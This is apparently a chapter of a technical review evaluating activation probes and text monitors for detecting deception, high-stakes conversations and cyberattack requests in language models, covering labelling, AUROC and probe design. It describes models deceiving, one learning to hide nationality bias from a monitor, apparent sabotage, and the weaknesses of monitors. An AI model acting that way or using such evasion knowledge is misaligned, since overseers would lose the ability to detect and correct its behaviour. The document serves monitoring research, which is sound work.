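Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a MASK scenario in which a secret service agent has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini assured the President that the documents were safe, but it also described the agent snapping to attention and speaking in a steady voice. MASK would label this response as dishonest, but it reads more like fiction, and writing a character's lies in a story isn't lying to the reader.

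Smith and colleagues then asked four Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. Three of them rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to guess the job of the person who wrote a MASK prompt, it often said AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the questions themselves may have prompted this suspicion, so the answers don't establish what the models represented while role-playing. They are still a good reason not to treat every false answer in a story as an attempt to deceive.

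The same doubt applies to a popular test in which a model plays a trading bot, trades on an illegal tip and then has to report to its manager. If the model treats the scenario as fiction, it may be deceiving only the fictional manager.

In another test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help to build a weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which on its own looks like deliberate sabotage, and then immediately explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. That explanation would defeat any attempt to fool the user, so the wrong letter was probably a compromise between the model's training to refuse and the demand for a letter.

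### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers who train a behaviour into a model know when to expect it. For the sleeper agents described earlier, the label recorded whether the prompt would trigger the planted behaviour. Smith and colleagues question whether such behaviour is strategic deception or something closer to a reflex, like an opossum playing dead. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

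Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which the monitor did not detect. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may have picked up a habit of using harsher words for some applicants. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but a label based on the outcome would be "deceptive" in both cases.

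Researchers can also try to give a model a known belief by training it on invented documents that treat a false claim as true, and then get it to lie about that claim. This training sometimes fails, especially for implausible claims, so they still have to question the model to find out whether it worked. If they have also trained it to hide the belief, its answers are no longer reliable. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect other behaviour, such as a belief about the user's gender, which can influence the model's replies even when it won't state the belief.

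### Generated text and a model as judge

Some targets don't depend on a model's intentions. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes probes for finding conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical advice. A person can judge this from the conversation, at least in principle. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write and label the training data.

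The researchers' first attempts relied too heavily on a few telling words, so they split the work into steps. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations with similar themes but different stakes. In one pair, the first situation has a teacher and her students discovering that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, and the second has a class losing interest in its composting project. GPT-4o then turned each situation into something a user might write, in a range of tones, lengths, languages and styles. The researchers instructed it to make the two texts in each pair as similar as possible. At this point, the label recorded what they had asked GPT-4o to write.

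GPT-4o then rated the stakes of each text from 1 to 10, along with its confidence in the rating. McKenzie and colleagues removed texts rated 4 to 7 or with a confidence below 8, and labelled the rest as low stakes (1 to 3) or high stakes (8 to 10). They didn't define "high-stakes" in the prompt and told GPT-4o to use its prior knowledge, so the labels reflect GPT-4o's understanding of the term.

They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a text and how often they occur, and removed the texts with the most misleading words. "Crisis" and "emergency" suggested high stakes, while "minor" and "whiskers" suggested low stakes. The classifier was 88.9% accurate on the training data, so most labels could be predicted from vocabulary alone. Filtering didn't remove every cue, and phrases such as "minor wound" could still mislead the probes in serious situations.

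McKenzie and colleagues tested the probes on texts from six existing datasets, including medical reports and social media posts about mental health. These texts were very different from the training texts, but GPT-4o labelled both, and the researchers again removed unclear cases. (They give the confidence cut-off as 8 in one place and 6 in another.) They acknowledge that the probes may simply have learned to reproduce GPT-4o's interpretation.

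To check the labels, the main contributors to the project rated 20 texts from each test dataset, with two people rating each text. On average, a rater agreed with GPT-4o 86.7% of the time but with the other rater only 77.6% of the time. This would happen if the raters departed from GPT-4o's labels independently of each other. They would then agree whenever both matched GPT-4o or both differed from it, which gives

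$$0.867^2 + 0.133^2 \approx 0.769$$

The raters agreed with each other only slightly more than 76.9% of the time. If they had shared an idea of high stakes that differed from GPT-4o's, they should have agreed noticeably more often, so this is decent evidence for the labels. But the samples were small. For a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, many of which depend on cultural knowledge, the two raters agreed on 58% of texts, with a margin of error of 21 points. The raters were also members of the project, and the texts came from datasets that had already been filtered to remove unclear cases.

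McKenzie and colleagues' second argument is that the ratings correlate with some dangerous behaviour. This adds little support, because a higher stakes rating went with more deception by the model in only two datasets. Two others showed no clear relationship, and one showed the reverse.

### What removing ambiguous cases does to the score

Removing ambiguous cases makes sense because, when both labels are defensible, marking a probe wrong for choosing one only adds noise. But stakes are a matter of degree. A rating of 5 could mean that GPT-4o could not determine the stakes or that they were moderate, and anyone who uses the probe has to set a threshold somewhere among the moderate cases.

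Suppose that half of the high-stakes texts and half of the low-stakes texts are clear, and the rest are borderline. If we pick one text from each class at random, both are clear a quarter of the time, one is clear half of the time, and neither is clear a quarter of the time. Say that the probe ranks the two texts correctly in 98%, 85% and 60% of these cases. Its AUROC on all the texts is

$$0.25 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.25 \times 0.60 = 0.82$$

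Removing the borderline texts raises the same probe's AUROC to 0.98. These numbers are made up, but the score will rise whenever the borderline texts are harder to rank than the rest. The average AUROC of about 0.92 that McKenzie and colleagues report for their best probes therefore applies to texts that GPT-4o could classify fairly easily. An operator also can't use it to work out how many moderate cases would set off an alarm at a given threshold.

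Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, which look very similar to requests from people defending their own systems. They deliberately included "hard negatives" in their test data, harmless requests that a probe could easily mistake for attacks. A case can be hard without being ambiguous, because a specialist might be certain that a request is defensive even though it uses the vocabulary of an attack. If the judge isn't a specialist, a filter based on its confidence could remove hard cases along with ambiguous ones.

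Some of the other negatives in Kramár and colleagues' tests come from ordinary user traffic. These requests are labelled harmless because of where they came from, so an attack hidden among them would also be labelled harmless unless someone had already found it.

### Domain experts

Experts can sometimes resolve cases that a general-purpose judge can't. *Revealing the True Indicators* (2025), which isn't about probes, describes how security analysts read reports on cyberattacks and decided which web addresses, file fingerprints and similar details were real signs of an attack. Junior analysts reviewed labels from an automated tool called LANCE and corrected the ones they thought were wrong, and a senior analyst settled disagreements.

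These labels record what experts concluded from the evidence they had, which for the junior analysts was only the report and LANCE's labels and explanations. People sometimes accept a suggestion they wouldn't have come up with themselves, so some of LANCE's mistakes may have survived in the labels, which the researchers then used to measure LANCE's accuracy. Labelling everything before seeing any suggestions would be slower but would avoid this problem.

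Expertise is less helpful for labelling deception. A virologist can confirm that a model's answer about a virus is wrong, but has no special insight into whether the model knew it was wrong.

### Checks on the model's own answers

A more direct way to separate lies from mistakes is to ask the model twice. MASK first uses neutral questions to find out what the model believes, such as when the Eiffel Tower was completed. It then repeats the question under pressure, for example by adding that the user's boss thinks it was 1905. The label records whether the two answers contradict each other. If the model got the date right the first time and wrong the second, ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

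A contradiction between two of a model's answers is a label for lying only if the model's belief stays the same across both. Smith and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop this identity. They think the prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case calling itself Qwen was honest. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. In the MASK scenarios, telling models to stop role-playing almost always made them stop. A contradiction could therefore come from an honest answer in one setting and from role-play in another.

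Smith and colleagues also consider ignoring intent and detecting any statement the model knows to be false. They suggest that this would catch all strategic deception, but Berger found that models can mislead people using only true statements, so the claim seems too strong. Researchers would also still need to find out what the model knows.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a written plan to deceive someone is about the clearest evidence for a label of deception. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated deception without written reasoning. But this method labels deception without a written plan "honest". A probe trained on these labels might learn only to recognise text about deceiving people, and the test data couldn't reveal this, because every example labelled deceptive would contain such text.

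### Training with few positive examples

Reliable labels for misbehaviour are likely to be scarce, while examples of ordinary behaviour are plentiful. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether probes can learn from such imbalanced data. They trained several types of probe to recognise either spam emails or dishonest answers from the MASK benchmark, using as few as one positive example.

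With 1 to 10 positives, adding many negatives worked better on average than using equal numbers of each. For the five best types of probe, it raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam, with 1,750 negatives, and by 0.055 on MASK, with 340. With 50 to 150 positives, the advantage almost disappeared. The extra negatives probably help because they cover more of the variation in ordinary activations than a handful of examples can. On spam sent by text message, which the probes hadn't trained on, AUROC rose by only 0.012 with 1 to 10 positives, and the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by about 3 points.

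Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, write additional spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way worked about as well as having twice as many real ones. Multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, possibly because they began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style, and some of the generated emails were very similar to each other.

The researchers wanted to test the spam probes only on emails the model could classify, so they prompted it to label each email as spam or not and kept those it labelled correctly. Prompting the model would therefore have been 100% accurate on the test emails. The experiment shows that a probe can learn from a few examples to recover a classification the model already makes correctly, which is easier than detecting spam in general.

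The method also depends on the few positives being labelled correctly. If one of three supposed examples of deception is really role-play, a third of the positive class is wrong. A single error matters less among the thousands of negatives, but any subtle deceptions that nobody has caught will be among them, labelled "honest".

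## How detection is scored

A detection probe gives each answer or conversation a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Researchers probing for grammar seldom faced this decision, because they took the most probable label for each word and counted how many labels were correct. The threshold determines how much bad behaviour a detector catches and how many false alarms it raises.

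### Computing an AUROC from six scores

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose a deception probe gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three deceptive answers, and 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 to three honest ones. Lowering the threshold moves both rates up, though not always together:

| Threshold | Deceptive answers flagged | Honest answers flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
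|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 100% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 100% | 67% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. AUROC is the area under this curve. Here the curve has a height of 1/3 until the false positive rate reaches 1/3, and a height of 1 from there on, so

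$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 = \tfrac{7}{9} \approx 0.78$$

Comparing pairs, as in the earlier example with allies and rivals, gives the same result, because the deceptive answer scores higher in seven of the nine pairs. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all six by ten would leave it at 0.78, but a threshold of 0.5 would then flag nothing. So a high AUROC doesn't provide a threshold or show that the scores are calibrated. If scores are calibrated, about 70% of the cases with a score of 0.7 are real. In the study of high-stakes conversations described earlier, McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes mostly underestimated the stakes compared with GPT-4o's labels. Calibration was especially poor on social media posts about mental health. Most of the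 language models they tested as monitors were poorly calibrated too.

AUROC also does not depend on how rare the behaviour is. If each honest answer appeared 1,000 times, the AUROC would still be 0.78. But a threshold of 0.5 would flag 1,000 honest answers along with the two deceptive ones. Precision, the share of flagged answers that are deceptive, would fall from 67% to 0.2%.

The third omission is how well a detector works at low false positive rates. An operator who blocks a user or calls in a reviewer at every alarm can tolerate few false alarms, perhaps on 1% of harmless conversations. False positive rates up to 1% cover a hundredth of the ROC curve's width, so they can contribute at most 0.01 to the area under it. A detector could therefore have an AUROC of 0.99 and catch nothing at any false positive rate below 1%.

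Many papers therefore also report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, usually 1%. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports a "log-space" AUROC. On a logarithmic axis, the range from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the range from 1% to 10%. Kramár and colleagues score their Gemini probes with a weighted error.

### The high-stakes probes

McKenzie and colleagues reported both kinds of score, and the two give rather different impressions. They trained their probes on activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, using the about 8,000 synthetic texts generated by GPT-4o, and tested the probes on the six external datasets.

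The probe used in most experiments takes a weighted average over all the tokens in a conversation, with weights learned in training. Its mean AUROC was 0.916 on the external datasets, compared with more than 0.99 on held-out synthetic texts. A classifier based on word frequencies did much worse on the external data, so the probe wasn't relying on vocabulary alone.

The main comparison was with language models that read the conversation as text. Some received a prompt asking whether the stakes were high, and others had extra training on the same synthetic data. The probes did about as well as the models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Llama-3.3-70B, prompted to judge the conversation itself, did slightly better than the probe on its own activations, with a mean AUROC of 0.929. (Another table in the appendix gives 0.970 for this monitor and higher scores for some of the smaller ones, so the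 gap may be larger.)

McKenzie and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. For Llama-3.3-70B the ratio is over 8 million. These figures assume that Llama-3.3-70B is already answering the user, so getting its activations takes no extra computation. They also assume that Llama-3.3-70B has to reread the whole conversation when prompted as a monitor. McKenzie and colleagues point out that it could instead keep the conversation as it is and answer a question added at the end, which would take much less computation, but they didn't test how well this works.

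At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes texts and the best text monitor detected 55%. Even the prompted 8-billion-parameter Llama did better than the probes on this measure. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither the probes nor most of the text monitors could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

Performance also varied between datasets. The probes had an AUROC of 0.95 on conversations with harmful requests, but on the mental health posts they did worse than nearly all the text monitors. They often flagged very short posts that lacked context, such as "What's the schedule?" In conversations where an assistant uses software tools, they missed cases where the stakes came from the setting. For example, a request for a stock price looks routine, but an error could be costly if the assistant works for a trading company.

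The researchers also wrote roughly 100 difficult prompts by hand. The probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency". Ethical-sounding language could make it classify a high-stakes prompt as low-stakes, as in one advocating "responsible money laundering". Humour or harmless surrounding text sometimes lowered the score of a serious request. One prompt, for example, asked for a three-day Barcelona itinerary and then for instructions on harassing people in the street. The researchers didn't report how often each kind of prompt misled the probe, so these examples are more useful for finding weaknesses than for estimating an error rate.

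### Precision when real cases are rare

The test sets were half high-stakes and half low-stakes, which is convenient for comparing monitors but unlike most real traffic. If a share $\pi$ of conversations are real cases, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{TPR}}{\pi \times \text{TPR} + (1 - \pi) \times \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take 100,000 conversations again, with one real case in 1,000. The best probe catches 43 of the 100 real cases and flags 1% of the other 99,900 conversations, which is 999 false alarms. Its precision is 43 out of 1,042, or about 4%, so a reviewer would read about 24 flagged conversations to find one real case. The best text monitor catches 55 with the same number of false alarms, for a precision of about 5%.

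High-stakes conversations are probably much more common than one in 1,000, since the definition includes ordinary requests for medical advice. If they made up 10% of traffic, the probe's precision would be 83%. One in 1,000 seems a more reasonable guess for deception or serious misuse, though it may well be too high.

If one text in 1,000 is high-stakes, a probe that catches 43% of them would need a false positive rate of about 0.04% for half of its alarms to be real. None of the six test sets is large enough to measure a rate that low. The largest has 2,984 texts, including 1,492 low-stakes ones, so a false positive rate of 0.04% would produce less than one false alarm on average. The smallest has 43 low-stakes texts. A single false alarm there gives a false positive rate of 2.3%, so the true positive rate "at a 1% false positive rate" is the rate at zero false alarms.

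### A cheap first stage

A false alarm matters much less if it only triggers a second, more careful check. In a cascade, a probe that uses little compute scores every conversation and passes some of them to a monitor that uses much more. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a first stage could reasonably operate at a false positive rate of 20–40%, where their probes catch a much larger share of high-stakes texts than at lower rates.

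Suppose the probe flags 20% of harmless conversations and 90% of real cases. It would send 19,980 harmless conversations and 90 real cases from the 100,000 above to the expensive text monitor, reducing the number that monitor has to process by about 80%. If the monitor catches 55% of real cases at a false positive rate of 1%, and its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, the cascade would end with about 50 real cases and 200 false alarms, a precision of 20%. If both stages wrongly flag the same harmless conversations, nearly all of the text monitor's original 999 false alarms could remain. The cascade would still save money, but its precision would be no better than that of the text monitor alone.

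The cascade that McKenzie and colleagues tested works differently. They ranked all the texts by the probe's score, sent a chosen percentage from around the median to a language model, and averaged its score with the probe's. The other texts kept the probe's score. They used the median to find the texts the probe was least certain about, because the probe was poorly calibrated and a score of 0.5 didn't reliably indicate uncertainty.

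With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama as the second stage, sending it 40% of the texts worked as well as running it on all of them. Even a weaker fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters improved on the probe alone, which suggests that the probe and the model made different mistakes. But adding a prompted 1-billion-parameter model made the results much worse, and no cascade outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

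Choosing texts around the median makes sense when half of all texts are high-stakes, because the median then lies near the boundary between the classes. In traffic with one high-stakes conversation in 1,000, the median conversation would almost certainly be harmless, and the expensive monitor would mostly process ordinary chat. McKenzie and colleagues tried sending the highest-scoring texts instead and found this less consistent, but that test also used balanced data. They write that they wouldn't recommend their version for deployment, because a real system would flag high-stakes conversations for further processing.

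### Text monitors as the rival

These comparisons use a text monitor of a given cost as the baseline, where Hewitt and Liang used random labels. An operator needs to know whether reading the text would work better than the probe, and how much it would cost.

Whether a probe does better than a text monitor can depend on which monitor is used. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance topics in text. Classifiers using activations did better than the model's own answers in all twelve comparisons, but the best linear probe was 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points below text classifiers trained for the task. The activations therefore seem to contain information missing from the model's answers, though a trained classifier could get at least as much from the text.

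Comparing a probe with a weak baseline can make activations look more valuable than they are. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) used probes to decide when to abandon an AI agent's attempt at a task. In one setting, the savings were 41.6% with a probe and 9.9% with a scorer that used only simple features of the agent's behaviour. Adding those features to the probe brought no further gain. This is good evidence against using those features, but comparing the probe with a language model that reads the agent's full record would be a harder test. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of predicting events in stories, similarly cautions that outperforming particular text predictors doesn't show that the text lacks the information.

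According to *Telling FIBS* (2026), direct comparisons between probes and text-only monitors have had mixed results. In some of the work it cites, probes did as well as text-only monitors or better at predicting unsafe answers from a model's written reasoning. In another study, access to internal activity didn't help an automated auditor.

### Asking the model or reading its activations

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compared probes on GPT-4o's activations with the simplest text monitor, asking the model. They gave GPT-4o a passage, asked whether it contained harassment or violence, and used the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No". They did the same for the sentiment of film reviews and for whether GPT-4o's own answers to factual questions were correct.

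Asking the model was a strong baseline, especially when there were few labelled examples for training a probe. With enough examples, the probes could do better, most clearly at finding wrong factual answers. But Tillman and Mossing kept only questions that GPT-4o got right all five times or wrong all five times. All the answers to a question therefore had the same label, and a probe could score well by recognising questions that are difficult for GPT-4o. Recognising those questions would still be useful for monitoring, but it makes a high score weaker evidence that the activations mark a particular answer as false.

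Combining the probe's score with GPT-4o's answer did little better than using whichever was better alone. This seems to conflict with the cascade results of McKenzie and colleagues, but their second stage was usually a different model from the one the probes read. Their probes improved every text monitor except Llama-3.3-70B, the model whose activations they read. Llama-3.3-70B was also the strongest monitor, which may fully explain why the probes didn't improve it.

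Tillman and Mossing didn't train a text monitor, though they mention that a much smaller moderation model, trained on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods for harassment and violence. They also put little effort into the prompts and didn't let the model reason before answering, so a better text monitor might have closed more of the gap. McKenzie and colleagues did optimise their prompts, and their probes outperformed the best prompted model only with the help of labelled examples from the test sources, which they didn't give to the text monitors.

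### A matched comparison

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, made the comparison more even by training four types of probe and a text monitor with 7 billion parameters on the same 20,000 labelled responses. The probes used activations from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They also tested Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety monitor with 4 billion parameters. The task was to identify harmful responses that Qwen2.5-32B had given to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

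They set each threshold on a small calibration set, aiming for a false positive rate of 1% or 5%, and measured what happened on new responses. The "mean" probe below averages activations over the whole text, and the "rolling" probe uses the highest average score in any stretch of 16 tokens. All rates are in percent:

| Monitor | AUROC | Aim 1%: caught | Aim 1%: false alarms | Aim 5%: caught | Aim 5%: false alarms |
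|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 89.6 | 3.9 | 98.6 | 19.0 |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 92.8 | 6.8 | 96.2 | 12.2 |
| Trained text monitor | 0.995 | 92.8 | 0.2 | 98.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95.1 | 2.1 | 96.8 | 5.6 |

The AUROCs are all close to 1, but the false positive rates differ greatly. At the stricter threshold, the rolling probe and the trained text monitor both caught 92.8% of harmful responses, with false positive rates of 6.8% for the probe and 0.2% for the text monitor. If one response in 1,000 were harmful, the probe's precision would be about 1% and the text monitor's about 32%. The 32% is uncertain because the text monitor's false positive rate is based on a single false alarm among 483 safe responses, but its precision is clearly higher than the probe's.

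The probes' thresholds also missed their target false positive rates badly. The mean probe's rate was 19% instead of 5%. Guan and colleagues point out that the calibration set had only 51 safe responses, so a 1% target allows no false alarms and a 5% target allows two. The small sample probably doesn't fully explain the miss, because if the responses were independent, a threshold with a true false positive rate of 19% would flag two or fewer of 51 safe responses well under 1% of the time. But the researchers kept all responses to the same prompt together when dividing the data, so the 51 responses may have been less varied than 51 independent ones.

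The probes did better when the monitors had to raise an alarm while Qwen2.5-32B was still writing. The rolling probe caught 91.3% of harmful responses and raised false alarms on 1.7% of the 172 safe ones (three responses). Qwen3Guard caught 94.8% and raised false alarms on 5.8% (ten responses). Qwen3Guard was quicker, with a median first alarm 3% of the way through the response, compared with 14% for the probe.

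Qwen3Guard required about 760,000 times as much extra computation as the rolling probe. The probe loses this advantage if the operator has to run the text through Qwen2.5-32B just to get activations, as Guan and colleagues did when they tested the probes on responses from other models. Running that 32-billion-parameter model takes more computation than running either text monitor.

### Do activations contain anything the text lacks?

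Guan and colleagues also tried to predict whether a model's answer would be harmful before the model wrote it. Given only the prompt, text monitors were close to chance. The rolling probe reached an AUROC of 0.696 using activations from Qwen2.5-32B as it read the other model's hidden reasoning. Text monitors given the same reasoning scored 0.672 and 0.649. Some prompts had led to both safe and harmful answers. When only answers to the same prompt were compared, the probe scored 0.597 and the text monitors scored 0.708 and 0.798. Access to the reasoning helped, but reading it through activations was not consistently better than reading it as text.

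These activations came from a different model, so they couldn't contain anything private to the model that produced the answer. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested for such private information in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They asked models whether people posting on a forum were in the wrong, and added a hint about the answer the user wanted. When a model followed the hint, a monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

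The monitors were small sets of extra weights that let the model answer a question about its own saved activations, which makes them more powerful than ordinary probes. Some were trained on activations from the original run, and others on activations the same model produced when it reread an altered version of the conversation. One version paraphrased the user's message, another put the whole conversation into a single message, and a third kept the conversation word for word but added a note that it was a replay.

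Across four models, monitors using the original activations had average AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. For each model, the best altered version scored within 0.014 of the original. Running the same model on the transcript again could therefore recover almost all of the useful information. The original activations still did slightly better for every model, including against versions that kept the text word for word.

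The advantage was often larger on cases where paraphrasing the question changed the answer the model gave without a hint. Oldfield and colleagues also tried a baseline that used only how strongly the model preferred its answer in the original run. Its AUROC was 0.92 to 0.96 overall, but up to 0.275 lower on the paraphrase-sensitive cases than on the others. The monitors with the original activations also did worse on these cases, but still had the highest average. Oldfield and colleagues don't claim to know why the advantage was often larger there. A plausible reason is that the meaning of the text doesn't determine the model's behaviour in such cases, so activations computed from the exact wording help a monitor more.

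## Designing a probe for detection

Researchers studying representations often kept their probes simple, but a company that wants to catch cyberattacks can use whichever design makes the fewest serious mistakes. The choice depends on the traffic the probe will monitor and how serious a missed attack or a false alarm would be.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read activations from a layer halfway through the model. The training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short attack requests or ordinary harmless prompts. But Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several code repositories, and an attacker can hide one harmful request among them. Training a probe on prompts that long cost 22 times as much, partly because the activations didn't fit in the chips'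 memory. The researchers therefore wanted a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

### From token scores to one decision

A probe of this kind gives every token a score, and some rule has to turn those scores into a single number. The simplest rule is mean pooling. If $h_j$ is the activation of token $j$ and the prompt has $n$ tokens, then

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j$$

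The other designs first pass each activation through a small network with two layers of 100 units, which produces a new vector $y_j$. An attention probe then gives each token a value, $v \cdot y_j$, and a weight, $e^{q \cdot y_j}$, and takes the weighted average. Training sets the vectors $v$ and $q$. Each pair of them is a "head", and a probe with $H$ heads adds up their averages:

$$f_{\text{attention}} = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q_k \cdot y_j}\,(v_k \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q_k \cdot y_j}}$$

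MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, drops the weights and takes the highest value that each head finds anywhere in the prompt:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \max_{j}\,(v_k \cdot y_j)$$

The maximum of rolling means is a compromise. It computes the attention-weighted average inside every stretch of $w$ neighbouring tokens, ten by default, and keeps the highest. For one head,

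$$f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_{t} \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

Suppose a harmful sentence has ten tokens with a value of 4 each, and ordinary tokens have a value of −1. In a short attack, ten ordinary tokens accompany the sentence, and in a long attack 999,990 do. A third text has a million harmless tokens, one of which happens to have a value of 5. Harmful tokens get an attention weight of 20 and all others a weight of 1. With a single head, the rules give these scores:

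| Rule | Short attack | Long attack | Long harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 3.8 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| MultiMax | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 4.0 | 4.0 | −0.4 |

With an alarm threshold of 0, the mean and attention probes detect the short attack but miss the long one. In the long attack, ordinary tokens outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to one, so giving the harmful tokens a weight of 20 makes little difference. MultiMax detects both attacks but also flags the harmless text because of one odd token. The rolling mean classifies all three texts correctly, but it would also have raised a false alarm if the odd token had had an attention weight of 20, because the window containing that token would then have scored 3.1.

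Kramár and colleagues justified MultiMax by saying that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long prompts. In their main results, as in the example, the attention probe had the opposite problem. It flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed 87.88% of the long attacks.

Any rule that takes a maximum gets more chances to go wrong as the text gets longer. If each position sets off a false alarm with probability $p$, independently of the others, a harmless prompt with $n$ positions does so with probability

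$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a probe has a one-in-a-million chance $p$ of wrongly flagging each token, and tokens are independent, its chance of wrongly flagging a prompt is 1% at 10,000 tokens and 59% at 900,000. Real tokens aren't independent, but false positives on long prompts were still common in practice. A MultiMax probe flagged 7.76% of long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82.14%.

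### Fifty, five and two

Each probe also needed a threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose the one that minimised a weighted average of error rates on separate validation data:

$$\text{weighted error} = \frac{\sum_i w_i \times \text{error}_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Each $\text{error}_i$ is the false positive rate on one harmless dataset or the share of attacks missed on one attack dataset. The weight is 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on hard negatives, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

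One more percentage point of false alarms on an ordinary dataset counts as much as ten more points of missed attacks on an attack dataset. The researchers chose these weights because attacks are very rare and they wanted the probe almost never to flag an ordinary prompt, though they could accept an occasional false alarm on a security question.

The weights are less lenient towards attackers than they seem, because they apply to rates and not to numbers of prompts. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are attacks, one percentage point of false alarms is 999 harmless prompts, while ten points of missed attacks is ten attacks. Treating these as equally bad makes a missed attack about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one prompt in 100,000 were an attack, the same weights would make a missed attack about 10,000 times as bad.

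### Results on long prompts

The table shows the main results, in percent. The moving-average probe is a linear probe whose running score gives half its weight to the newest token and half to everything before it. Its final score is the highest value the running score reaches.

| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Long attacks missed | Test error |
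|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05 | 0.5 | 99.13 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.01 | 13.55 | 1.73 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 87.88 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.17 | 1.34 | 2.38 |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected) | 0.7 | 1.23 | 3.03 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.06 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2 | 0.2 | 13.42 | 2.21 |

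The miss rates for monitors without long-prompt training are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks. If the set was that size, the mean-pooled probe missed 229 attacks, Flash missed 14, and the selected probe missed seven. The selected probe did nearly as well as the attention probe trained on long prompts, even though it had never trained on one.

"Test error" is the weighted error on the test data. Applying the stated weights to the nine published error rates gives about 12.3% for the mean-pooled probe, 4.2% for the selected probe and 3.1% for Flash. These figures differ from the published totals, which must combine the data in some other way, but both sets rank the three monitors in the same order.

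Kramár and colleagues wrote that one variant, which is trained with rolling means and applies the MultiMax rule afterwards, outperforms all the language models. But its test error was 2.50%, which is higher than that of both Flash and Pro. They chose a different probe because this variant's results varied much more between training runs.

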